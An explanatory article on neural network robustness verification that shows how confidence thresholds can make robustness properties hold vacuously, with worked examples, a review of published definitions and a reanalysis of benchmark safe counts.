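# Vacuous robustness proofs and the choice of confidence thresholds in neural network verification

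## What does a robustness verifier prove, and why add a confidence condition?

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Its best-known application is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input, such as faint noise on a photograph, do not change the network's answer. Researchers have recently added confidence conditions, so that the requirement applies only where the network's confidence is high enough. However, if no input meets the condition, the property holds for any network, and logicians call such a truth vacuous.

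### From logits to confidence

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input it computes one raw score per class, the logit, and its answer is the class with the largest logit. Logits have no fixed scale, so designers usually pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(y) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{e^{y_1} + e^{y_2} + \dots + e^{y_m}}$$

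Here $y_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $m$ is the number of classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls the largest of these numbers the network's confidence.

A hypothetical classifier distinguishes between three traffic signs. It receives a clean photograph of a stop sign, then the same photograph with a little noise.

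| Class | Logit, clean | Softmax, clean | Logit, noisy | Softmax, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 84.4% | 2.0 | 38.6% |
| Yield | 2.0 | 11.4% | 2.2 | 47.2% |
| Speed limit | 1.0 | 4.2% | 1.0 | 14.2% |

On the clean photograph the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. They add up to 64.7, so the confidence is 54.6 divided by 64.7, or 84.4%. The noise changes the answer to "yield", with a confidence of only 47.2%, and shrinks the logit gap, the difference between the two largest logits, from 2 to 0.2. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

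A softmax confidence of 84.4% does not necessarily mean that the network is right on 84.4% of inputs with that confidence.

### Local robustness as a query

The clean photograph in this example is the seed input, the point around which a robustness question revolves. A classifier is locally robust at a seed $x_0$ with tolerance ε if it assigns the seed's class to every input within distance ε:

$$\forall x:\ \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x_0)$$

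For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value, so a tolerance of 2/255 lets every value move up or down by as much as two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values. With five options for each, the neighbourhood holds up to 5^3072 different image files, a number with more than 2,000 digits. People want a proof because that is too many to test.

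*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query as a triple of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The query holds if every input that satisfies P produces an output that satisfies Q. For local robustness, P is "within ε of the seed" and Q is "same class as the seed". A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

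For the stop sign, Q requires the stop logit to exceed both the yield logit and the speed-limit logit. Softmax isn't needed to check this, because it never changes the order of the classes. A robustness query doesn't constrain confidence unless someone explicitly adds a condition for it.

### What the verdicts promise

A verifier is a program that takes a query and a time limit and returns *safe* if it proves the property, *unsafe* if it finds a counterexample, or *timeout* if it runs out of time. Some tools can also stop early and return *unknown*.

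A verifier is sound if it declares a property to hold only when it does. A complete verifier, given enough time and memory, also reaches the correct verdict on every query. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that incomplete verifiers are typically still sound, so their weakness is that they leave some queries undecided.

A toy network in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) shows how a verifier can leave a question open. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. Tracking every possible output exactly takes a lot of computation in large networks, so the method encloses the outputs in a simpler shape that is certain to contain them. For this network the enclosure runs from 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2, as a few lines of algebra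 outside the paper confirm. The enclosure therefore proves that the output always stays below 3.5. It cannot prove that the output stays below 2.5, although that is also true, because the enclosure extends past 2.5. A complete verifier would continue, for instance by splitting the input region into pieces and enclosing the outputs of each more tightly, until it found a proof or a counterexample or ran out of time.

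A verifier's soundness guarantee applies to a mathematical network, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong verdicts on these networks. The networks were built specifically to cause these errors, so the result does not show that verifiers often wrongly certify ordinary networks. It does mean that a safe verdict applies to the deployed system only to the extent that the system's arithmetic matches the arithmetic the verifier assumed.

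### How benchmarks count safe cases

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers give each tool a long list of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out these rules for a field of seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scoring for thirteen. The competition's files describe the counterexample rather than the property, so the result tables use "unsat" (no such counterexample exists) for the safe verdict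 and "sat" for the unsafe one.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, returned 1,982 safe and 1,182 unsafe verdicts on the 3,373 instances of the main track, which include aircraft controllers and power grids as well as image classifiers. On the benchmark for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes, it proved 127 of 200 instances safe and found counterexamples for 33, leaving 40 undecided. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tries an attack and then a quick enclosure, also found 33 counterexamples on this benchmark but proved no instances safe.

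The benchmark's designers removed images that a basic enclosure could already prove and kept a small proportion, around 18%, with known counterexamples, so the safe share of 127 in 200 doesn't estimate how robust the networks are on photographs in general. The share also depends heavily on the data. König ran verifiers on 2,500 queries for each of two image collections, all with a tolerance of 0.012. For handwritten digits, at least one of three GPU-based tools returned a safe verdict on 2,180 queries and an unsafe verdict on 128. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 102 safe and 2,262 unsafe.

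Researchers who train robust networks prefer a related figure called certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. One CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition report has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a tolerance of 2/255. The verifier timed out on a further 6.58% of the network's 10,000 queries, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

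Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a newcomer, Agate, whose developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The organisers can easily catch a false "unsafe" because the tool must supply an input that anyone can run through the network. They can catch a false "safe" only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer was known in advance. Some benchmark designers therefore plant counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to supply a proof with each "safe" verdict.

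All these precautions concern whether the property is true. A true property is worth 10 points and counts toward the safe share, regardless of why it is true.

### Why add confidence?

Each local verdict covers one seed, but a deployed classifier will receive inputs that nobody chose as seeds. Global robustness would cover those too, since it requires *every* pair of inputs within ε of each other to share a class, but no useful classifier has this property. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a short proof. On a straight line between two inputs of different classes, the class must change somewhere. On either side of that change are two inputs, arbitrarily close together, with different classes, so the property fails for any ε above zero.

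In the paper's smallest example, a classifier with a single numerical feature switches class at 0.69459459. The inputs 0.6945 and 0.6946 get different classes, and closer pairs are easy to find. The argument assumes that inputs can vary continuously. If they move in fixed steps, as in an image file, the argument still holds once ε is at least one step.

Izza and Marques-Silva go further and claim that a classifier that a tool has declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. That claim is too strong. In their own example, the seed 0.7 is robust for every tolerance below about 0.0054, even though a boundary lies nearby. They do show that verifying robustness at sampled seeds cannot guarantee it across the whole input space.

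At a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest softmax value, and because all the values sum to one, neither can exceed one half. A property that applies only above a confidence threshold τ of 50% or more therefore does not apply at the boundary itself. Athavale and colleagues use this idea in their 2024 paper. They expect a good network to have low confidence near its boundaries, and they require two nearby inputs to share a class only if the confidence of at least one exceeds τ. The property should still catch networks whose confidence collapses over a short distance. In the invented stop sign example, the network violates the property at a threshold of 80% if the noise stays within ε, because the clean photograph has a confidence of 84.4% and its noisy neighbour is assigned to another class.

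The other argument for a confidence condition concerns how people use the network's output. Afzal and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that a network classifies correctly with 85.64% confidence. After a perturbation of up to 16/255, the network classifies it as "deer", but with only 24.13% confidence, compared with 20.42% for "horse". Under the standard definition, this one example is enough to make the network unsafe. They ask whether a network should fail verification if all its misclassifications have such low confidence, and propose a relaxed property that tolerates them.

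Athavale and colleagues make the same case in their 2026 paper with an image that a network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence. Altering a few pixels changes the answer to cat, with 60% confidence. If the operator rejects every answer below 80%, or sends it to a person for inspection, the error causes no harm. A wrong answer at 80% or more could cause harm, because the operator would probably accept it.

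This argument holds only if the operator sets low-confidence answers aside, using the same threshold as the verifier. In a system that acts on the top class regardless of confidence, the deer at 24.13% is an error like any other, and a property that exempts it overlooks an error that matters. The boundary argument doesn't depend on how people use the output, because global robustness cannot be achieved without some exemption.

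Either way, the query is now a conditional statement, which is true whenever its condition is false. Suppose a property protects only seeds with a confidence of at least 90%. The stop sign's confidence is 84.4%, so the property does not cover it. The verifier would still return "safe" even if noise could make the network classify the sign as a yield sign or a speed limit, at any confidence.

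## How can a robustness property hold without constraining the network?

The statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The network's confidence on the stop sign is below the threshold, so A is false and the verifier correctly returns "safe".

### Why a false condition makes the statement true

General rules would not work without this convention, even though it can look like a trick. Suppose a warehouse requires two people to carry any parcel over 30 kilograms.

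| Parcel over 30 kg? | Two people carry it? | Rule followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

One person carrying a two-kilogram parcel should not break the rule, and the last row ensures this. But if no heavy parcel arrives all year, the warehouse has a perfect record, and an inspector cannot learn from it how the staff would handle one.

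A robustness property is a rule of this kind about every input in some set, and a counterexample corresponds to one person carrying a heavy parcel. To check a global property in their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues have a solver look for two inputs x and y that satisfy

$$\|x-y\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \ \wedge\ \mathrm{class}(x) \ne \mathrm{class}(y)$$

where conf(x) is the network's confidence on x. All three parts must be true together. If the confidence never exceeds τ, the middle part alone rules out every pair, and no counterexample exists whatever the classes are.

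A property's condition is usually false for most inputs. For example, standard robustness, meaning local robustness without a confidence condition, places no requirement on images further than ε from the seed, which is uncontroversial. Its condition is always true for at least the seed, which is at distance zero from itself. If a confidence condition is added, the combined condition can be false for every input, and the property then holds without constraining the network.

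### Strong robustness depends on the seed

Afzal and colleagues designed strong robustness to catch a collapse in confidence even when the class stays the same. In one of their examples, a network classifies a picture as a ship with 96.17% confidence. A perturbation of up to 16/255 leaves the class unchanged but cuts the confidence to 22.21%. Standard robustness permits this. Strong robustness uses two thresholds, with τ1 above τ2:

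$$\mathrm{conf}(x_0) \ge \tau_1 \ \rightarrow\ \forall x:\ \big(\|x-x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(x_0) \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau_2\big)$$

With τ1 at 90% and τ2 at 30%, the ship fails.

The confidence condition applies only to the seed, so running the network once on the seed is enough to tell whether the property is vacuous. It is vacuous exactly when the seed's confidence is below τ1. Afzal and colleagues call this outcome "trivial safe" and point out that the seed's confidence can be computed before the verifier starts.

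For a seed with confidence at or above τ1, strong robustness implies standard robustness, since every neighbour has to keep the seed's class. Below τ1, strong robustness holds however the network classifies the neighbours, so it doesn't imply standard robustness and its name is misleading. With a τ1 of 90%, for example, the stop sign is strongly robust even if noise within ε makes the network classify it as a yield sign.

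An earlier version treated such seeds in the opposite way. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared several definitions of robustness, including one they call strong classification robustness. It requires the score of the correct class to stay above a threshold η for every input within ε of the seed:

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \rightarrow\ f_c(x) > \eta$$

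Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of the correct class c. The definition has no clause about the seed's confidence. The seed belongs to its own neighbourhood, so a seed with a score of η or less violates the property. A low-confidence seed therefore fails this version but automatically passes the later one.

The two versions also use different reference classes. Casadio and colleagues' formula refers to the correct class, so for η above 0.5 a seed that the network misclassifies cannot pass. Afzal and colleagues compare each neighbour with the class the network gave the seed, even if that class is wrong.

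Afzal and colleagues describe the earlier version as a bound on the logit. This matches the experiments, in which Casadio and colleagues limited the raw scores to between −100 and 100 because their verifier, Marabou, could not handle softmax. Their theoretical comparison, however, assumes softmax probabilities, so there they recommend an η above 0.5 and cite earlier work that used 0.52. With a lower η, the property no longer guarantees the right answer. For example, if the correct class has 45% and another class has 50%, the property holds for an η of 0.4 even though the network is wrong. Afzal and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly requiring the class to stay the same, which lets them set τ2 well below 50%.

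Casadio and colleagues give a reason to exempt low-confidence seeds, although their own definition does not reflect it. Some images are ambiguous, and a small change to one of them should ideally change its class. In their example, a network gives a handwritten digit a 51% chance of being a 7. A small perturbation lowers this to 49%, and the network's answer becomes 9. Standard robustness counts this as a failure even though the probability hardly changed.

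A condition on the seed's confidence exempts this digit, but it uses the network's own confidence to determine which images are ambiguous. A clear photograph classified with 51% confidence receives the same exemption as the unclear digit, and a network with low confidence on every clear photograph would be exempt on all of them.

### Relaxed robustness permits some mistakes

Relaxed robustness puts the condition on the perturbed input instead of the seed:

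$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) \ge \tau \ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(x_0)$$

Afzal and colleagues write it slightly differently, as "the confidence is below τ or the class is the same", which is logically equivalent.

According to Afzal and colleagues, all the misclassifications within 16/255 of the horse photograph have low confidence, and the verifier proves relaxed robustness at a threshold of 80%. The property holds despite these mistakes because it permits misclassifications with confidence below the threshold.

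This guarantee is weak but not vacuous. The network's confidence on the seed image, the horse, is 85.64%, so at least one input in the neighbourhood meets the condition. The verifier also had to rule out a confident mistake anywhere in the neighbourhood, and another network with the same confidence on the seed could easily have failed that check.

Relaxed robustness is vacuous exactly when no input within ε of the seed has a confidence of at least τ in any class. It is therefore not vacuous if the seed itself reaches τ, and it may not be vacuous even if the seed falls below τ, because a neighbour may still reach it. Suppose the seed has a confidence of 40%, and an input within ε of it gets a different class at 95%. Relaxed robustness with a τ of 80% fails, whereas strong robustness with a τ1 of 80% holds vacuously.

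If a network's confidence stays below τ on every possible input, every relaxed query about that network is safe, for any seed and any tolerance. The proof then shows that the network's confidence is low, but it doesn't show whether the class stays the same when the input changes, which is what people usually want from a robustness proof.

### Global robustness needs a confident input somewhere

The practice of restricting a global property to confident inputs comes from computer security. Athavale and colleagues credit it to *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which describes classifiers trained to detect spam on Twitter and websites that hijack visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Local guarantees around test inputs were not enough because attackers can choose inputs unlike anything in the test data.

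Chen and colleagues observed that an attacker can change some features of an input very easily. For instance, a mining website can hide its hash function by renaming it. Their "high confidence" property covers any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in these "low-cost" features. If the classifier gives x a probability of at least δ of being malicious, it must also classify x′ as malicious. In the experiment on mining websites, δ is 0.98.

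The property protects only one class, and it has no tolerance ε because an attacker may change the low-cost features by any amount. These features can still change the decision near the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues wanted to allow this because the features improve accuracy when nobody is attacking.

A stronger property has no confidence condition and limits how far the classifier's raw score can fall when only low-cost features change. If the sigmoid function converts scores to probabilities, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89, and the classifier labels an input malicious whenever its score is at least 0. If the score can fall by at most 3.89, every input that starts with a probability of at least 0.98 will therefore still be classified as malicious.

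The stronger property limits how much the score can change when a low-cost feature changes, so it cannot hold merely because confident inputs are missing. If a classifier's scores range from −10 to 3, the high-confidence property holds vacuously because no input reaches the threshold of 3.89. Changing a low-cost feature could still lower the score from 3 to −10 and violate the limit. Chen and colleagues use the limit as a training constraint because it eliminates counterexamples faster.

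Athavale and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks in 2024, with a tolerance ε and protection for every class. They now call their original definition asymmetric global robustness:

$$\forall x,y:\ \|x-y\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(y)$$

Both inputs range over a domain that the user specifies. The symmetric version, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2026, requires both inputs to be confident before they must share a class:

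$$\forall x,y:\ \|x-y\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(y) > \tau \ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(y)$$

According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), global robustness without a confidence condition would require a strip of width ε between any two classes, in which either class is an acceptable answer. Ordinary training does not produce such strips. With a confidence condition, a strip of low confidence is enough.

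If the network's confidence does not exceed τ on any input in the domain, both global properties hold for every pair of inputs, however the network classifies them. Neither property can be vacuous otherwise, because a single input with confidence above τ meets both the asymmetric and the symmetric condition when x and y are both that input. The two properties therefore become vacuous at the same threshold, even though the symmetric one is easier to satisfy.

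If a network is confident on at least one input, it can't pass vacuously, but the guarantee may still not be useful. A network that gives every input the same class with 99% confidence satisfies both global properties at a threshold of 90%. A medical classifier whose confidence exceeds τ only when its answer is "healthy" satisfies the symmetric property for any tolerance, because two confident inputs never have different classes. The proof does exclude a confident diagnosis of illness near a confident "healthy", but the classifier meets that requirement by never confidently diagnosing illness.

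Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the problem in both papers. In 2024 they wrote that the confidence condition "can make low-confidence networks vacuously safe", but argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. That may be true, but someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the network is vacuously safe. In 2026 they called vacuous guarantees an inherent risk when no input in the domain can reach the verified confidence level, and added a simple check for confident inputs.

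### From the asymmetric property to the symmetric one

By Lemma 3.2 in the 2026 paper, a network that satisfies the global asymmetric property for a tolerance ε and a threshold τ also satisfies the global symmetric property for the same ε and any threshold τ′ ≥ τ.

If two inputs within ε of each other both have a confidence above τ′, the first also has a confidence above τ. The asymmetric property therefore already forces the second into the same class.

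The lemma holds for every confidence threshold τ′ up to 100%, including thresholds that no input can reach. A substantive asymmetric guarantee at 70% therefore implies a symmetric one at 99%, but the symmetric guarantee is vacuous if no input reaches 99% confidence.

For thresholds above 50%, the implication does not run the other way. Athavale and colleagues show this with a network that has a single number x as its input and two classes, A and B. The logit of A is x and the logit of B is always 0, so the answer is A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise. With two classes, the softmax confidence depends only on the logit gap, which here is the distance from x to 0:

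$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|x|}}$$

The confidence exceeds τ when |x| is greater than ln(τ/(1−τ)). For a threshold of 75%, this is ln 3, or about 1.099. The network confidently classifies inputs above 1.099 as A and inputs below −1.099 as B, leaving a low-confidence strip about 2.197 wide between them.

With ε set to 1.5, the symmetric property holds because two confident inputs of different classes are always more than 2.197 apart. But the inputs 1.1 and −0.4, which are exactly 1.5 apart, violate the asymmetric property. The network classifies 1.1 as A with 75.03% confidence, just above the threshold, and −0.4 as B with 59.9% confidence.

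A short calculation, not in the paper, gives the largest tolerance ε for each property. The asymmetric property holds as long as a confident input cannot cross the boundary, so ε can be at most ln(τ/(1−τ)), or 1.099 at a threshold τ of 75%. The symmetric property holds until ε exceeds the width of the whole low-confidence strip. That width is twice the asymmetric limit because, in this network, confidence rises equally fast on both sides of the boundary.

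### Raising the threshold

Suppose relaxed robustness fails at a threshold of 90%. Then some input near the seed has the wrong class and a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence is also at least 80%, so the property fails at 80% too. Therefore, if the property holds at 80%, it also holds at 90%. The same argument works for both global properties, because a pair that violates either one at a high threshold also violates it at every lower threshold.

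Raising τ can therefore only turn a false property into a true one. Setting τ to 0 gives standard robustness, so standard robustness implies relaxed robustness at every threshold. With ten classes, the largest softmax value is never below 10%, so any threshold up to 10% exempts nothing and also gives standard robustness.

Timeouts can make verdicts look less orderly. In Afzal and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one case was unsafe under standard robustness, timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80%, and was safe at 90% and 95%. The photograph shows a carpenter's kit, which the network recognises with 94.0% confidence. After a tiny perturbation, the network classifies it as an abacus with 38.23% confidence.

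The verdict is "safe" at both the 90% and 95% thresholds. At 90%, the relaxed property is not vacuous for this photograph because the seed meets the confidence condition. At 95%, the seed no longer meets it, so the pass is vacuous unless a neighbour does.

Strong robustness has two thresholds with opposite effects. Raising τ2 requires every neighbour to keep a higher confidence, so it can only turn a true property false. It doesn't affect seeds below τ1, because the property requires nothing of their neighbours. Raising τ1 can only turn a false property true. Afzal and colleagues found the expected pattern for the thresholds they varied, with safe verdicts becoming more common as they raised τ and unsafe verdicts becoming more common as they raised τ2.

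In strong robustness, τ1 appears only in the condition on the seed, so raising it never changes the requirement on the neighbours. Raising τ1 can therefore make a false property true only by exceeding the seed's confidence, in which case the property holds vacuously. With relaxed robustness, a case can also become safe because its misclassifications fall below the threshold while other inputs in the neighbourhood still reach it.

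A robustness property that holds at one confidence threshold also holds at all higher ones. Athavale and colleagues used this in 2024 to search for the lowest threshold at which a network is globally robust. Their search starts at 50%, moves to 75% if the property fails there, and keeps halving the remaining interval. For a network that assesses credit risk, it took 45 seconds and returned 75%, to the nearest five percentage points.

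An exact search for a confidence threshold always succeeds given enough time, because softmax never reaches 100% when the logits are finite, so every network satisfies both global properties at a threshold of 100%. If the highest confidence anywhere in the domain is 70%, every threshold from 70% upwards gives a proof, and the search might return 70% for a network that is not robust in any useful sense.

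### One network, four properties

The one-dimensional network from the lemma is small enough to check all four properties by hand. The calculations below are not from the paper. They restrict the domain to inputs from −2 to 2, where the confidence never exceeds 88.1%, and keep the tolerance at 1.5.

The examples for the two local properties use 0.5 as the seed, which the network classifies as A with 62.2% confidence. Its neighbourhood runs from −1 to 2. The network classifies the inputs below 0 as B, with its highest confidence, 73.1%, at −1, so the seed is not robust in the standard sense. For strong robustness, τ1 equals the threshold in the table and τ2 stays at 55%.

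| Property | Threshold 60% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unsafe | Safe, vacuous | Safe, vacuous |
| Relaxed | Unsafe | Safe, mistakes permitted | Safe, vacuous |
| Asymmetric global | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe, vacuous |
| Symmetric global | Unsafe | Safe | Safe, vacuous |

With a threshold of 60%, the seed's confidence is high enough for strong robustness to apply, and the neighbour at −1 violates it because it has a different class. This neighbour also violates relaxed robustness, because its confidence of 73.1% is above the threshold. The inputs 0.5 and −0.5 are a counterexample to the global properties, since they are 1 apart and have different classes, each with a confidence of 62.2%.

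At a threshold of 75%, the four properties give different results. The seed's confidence is now below τ1, so strong robustness is vacuous. Relaxed robustness holds because the misclassified neighbours all stay below 75% confidence, and it is not vacuous because the neighbours from 1.1 to 2 are classified correctly with at least 75% confidence. The asymmetric property fails on the pair 1.1 and −0.4, as in the lemma. The symmetric property holds with confident inputs on both sides of the boundary, which makes it the most informative pass in the table.

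At a 90% threshold, all four properties hold vacuously because the network's confidence is below 90% at the seed and at every other input in the domain. They would still hold if we replaced the logit of A with a zigzag that swings between −2 and 2 a hundred times across the domain, even though the network's answer would then flip back and forth between A and B.

Five of the seven safe results in the table are vacuous, but a verifier would report all seven as "safe". The property names can also mislead, because a seed can pass the strong property and fail the relaxed one. At a threshold of 70%, the seed 0.5 passes the strong property because its confidence of 62.2% is below τ1, but it fails the relaxed property because its neighbour at −1 is misclassified with 73.1% confidence.

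The result at 90% also depends on the domain. If the domain runs from −3 to 3, the confidence reaches 95.3% at the ends, and every input further than about 2.197 from the boundary exceeds the threshold. A change of 1.5 cannot move any of these inputs across the boundary, so both global properties hold non-vacuously with the same network, tolerance and threshold as before.

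## How far have vacuous passes inflated published safe counts?

Athavale and colleagues designed the toy network to separate two definitions, so its vacuous passes don't show how often the problem arises in practice. Afzal and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested confidence-based properties on standard benchmark networks. On one of their four image collections, every query passed strong robustness vacuously.

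### The networks and queries

Afzal and colleagues took their networks and query files, which specify standard robustness, from the 2021 to 2024 editions of VNN-COMP. To check a different property, they add a few layers to the end of the network that combine the logits into a single number. The verifier then only has to prove that this number stays on one side of a fixed value, so its code doesn't need to change. The main results come from α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in all four years.

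| Image collection | Networks | Queries | Confidence on the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3 small ones with ordinary training | 90 | All below 57% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8 trained to resist attacks | 305 | 51% to 98% in the published examples |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 3 with binarised layers | 45 | All 100% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1 with 138 million parameters | 18 | 94% in the published example |

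This makes 458 queries. The paper reports a much larger total, 8,870, because it counts a query again whenever the property or threshold changes.

The 90 MNIST queries come from only 15 images, each tested on three networks with tolerances of 0.03 and 0.05. The tolerance doesn't affect a network's confidence on the original image, so 45 confidence values determine which of the 90 queries are vacuous under strong robustness.

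### Every digit passes

For strong robustness, Afzal and colleagues set τ1 at 57.5%, because that was the average confidence over all their seeds. They set τ2, the level that every neighbour's confidence must exceed, at 30%, 35% and 40% in turn.

Unless all seeds have the same confidence, some fall below the average, so setting τ1 at the average practically guarantees vacuous passes. Their number depends on how the confidences are spread, which here differs sharply between collections. No MNIST seed reached 57% confidence, for reasons related to the scale of the networks' logits, so all 90 MNIST queries were trivially safe.

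The average also depends on which other networks are in the benchmark. By a calculation not in the paper, leaving out the traffic signs would lower it from 57.5% to about 53%, if every query counts equally. So whether a network classifies a photograph of a truck confidently enough for it to be worth testing would depend partly on how an unrelated network classifies road signs.

Under standard robustness, the same 90 queries gave 20% unsafe, 70% safe and 10% timeout. In numbers of queries, the two properties compare as follows:

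| Property on MNIST | Unsafe | Safe, not vacuous | Safe, vacuous | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 18 | 63 | 0 | 9 |
| Strong robustness, τ1 = 57.5% | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

For 18 queries, the verifier had already found an input that is within the tolerance but that the network assigns to a different class. All 18 pass the "strong" property, as do the nine queries that the verifier could not decide in time.

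In one of the paper's examples, the largest MNIST network correctly classifies a handwritten 4 with 23.56% confidence. Within a tolerance of 0.05, α,β-CROWN finds an altered version that the network classifies as a 9 with 21.18% confidence. In another, a 7 with 23.18% confidence becomes a 9 with 21.34%. The captions describe both digits as failing strong robustness, which is correct if τ1 is 22%. At the 57.5% used in the main experiment, however, both digits are strongly robust under the paper's own formula.

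Afzal (2026) includes this work in a doctoral thesis, *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, and limits the claim that strong robustness implies standard robustness to cases where strong robustness holds "non-trivially". None of the 90 MNIST passes meets that condition.

Under the earlier definition by Casadio and colleagues, seeds below the threshold automatically fail, so all 90 MNIST queries would fail at 57.5%. Two published definitions of much the same idea therefore give 100% safe and 0% safe on the same networks and images, and neither result depends on what happens when the images change.

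### Are the exempted mistakes real?

The case for exempting low-confidence seeds was that some images are ambiguous, which may or may not be true of these digits.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied this question in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, using the same three MNIST networks and the same two tolerances but about 1,000 images. They call a counterexample a false positive if the altered image resembles the class the network gave it. In one of their examples, a person could reasonably read the altered 0 as a 6.

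Checking every counterexample by hand would have taken too long, so they used a panel of nine other classifiers in place of a human judge. They then checked the panel's decisions by eye for the smallest network at a tolerance of 0.03. By their counts, 79 of its 695 counterexamples, or about 11%, were false positives, and the other 616 were genuine mistakes. (The paper gives the false positive rate as 12.86%, which does not match these counts.) Ambiguous handwriting therefore explains only a small part of the misclassifications near MNIST seeds, at least for this network.

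The larger sample also makes the networks look much less robust. Across all three networks and both tolerances, the verifier found counterexamples for 3,320 of 5,518 queries (60%) and proved standard robustness for 1,572 (28%). On the 90 competition queries, the corresponding figures were 20% and 70%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the competition's 15 images are a small sample.

The confidence on the larger set of seeds is also unreported. If it is as low as it is on the 15 competition images, strong robustness with τ1 at 57.5% would hold for all 5,518 queries, including the 3,320 with a known counterexample.

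### The rerun with a lower threshold

Afzal and colleagues noticed that all the MNIST cases were trivial and reran them with τ1 at 22%. They also lowered τ2, to 15%, 17% and 20%, because the definition requires τ2 to be below τ1.

In the rerun, some MNIST seeds still had confidence below 22%, so their queries were trivially safe. Once τ2 rose above 15%, these were the only safe verdicts. All the other queries were unsafe, and none timed out. The paper concludes that the networks are not strongly robust at these thresholds.

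The perfect score in the main experiment therefore came entirely from the choice of τ1. When τ1 was set to a value that some seeds could reach and τ2 was 17% or 20%, no query passed for a substantive reason.

However, an unsafe verdict in the rerun may not mean a misclassification. The handwritten 4 starts at 23.56%, so a drop of less than four percentage points violates a τ2 of 20%, even if the network still classifies every nearby input as a 4. Any seed that is robust in the standard sense can only have failed this way. The verifier also replaces softmax with an approximation that is stricter than the stated τ2, which can cause more failures. The rerun is good evidence that the earlier passes were empty, but weaker evidence that the networks behave badly.

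### The effect on the pooled results

Afzal and colleagues show "trivial safe" as a separate category in their charts for individual image datasets, and they explain in the text why all the MNIST cases belong to it.

*Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) also includes a chart that pools the collections and has only three categories: unsafe, safe and timeout. In the first version of the paper, this chart was in the main text and the more detailed ones were in the appendix, so a reader who skipped the appendix would not have learned that trivial cases existed. The revised version of February 2026 moves the pooled chart to the appendix as well, and Afzal's thesis reprints it with the same three categories.

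Neither version of the paper explains how the pooled chart treats the 90 trivial MNIST cases. The chart may count them as safe, as the formula does, leave them out, or use results from the rerun instead. The following calculations are not from the paper, and they apply only if the chart counts the trivial cases as safe.

A different pooled chart indicates that pooling gives each query equal weight. For standard robustness, 63 of the 90 MNIST queries and 220 of the 305 CIFAR-10 queries were safe. Together that is 283 of 395, or 71.65%, which matches the figure in the chart. A collection with many queries therefore influences the pooled result more than one with few.

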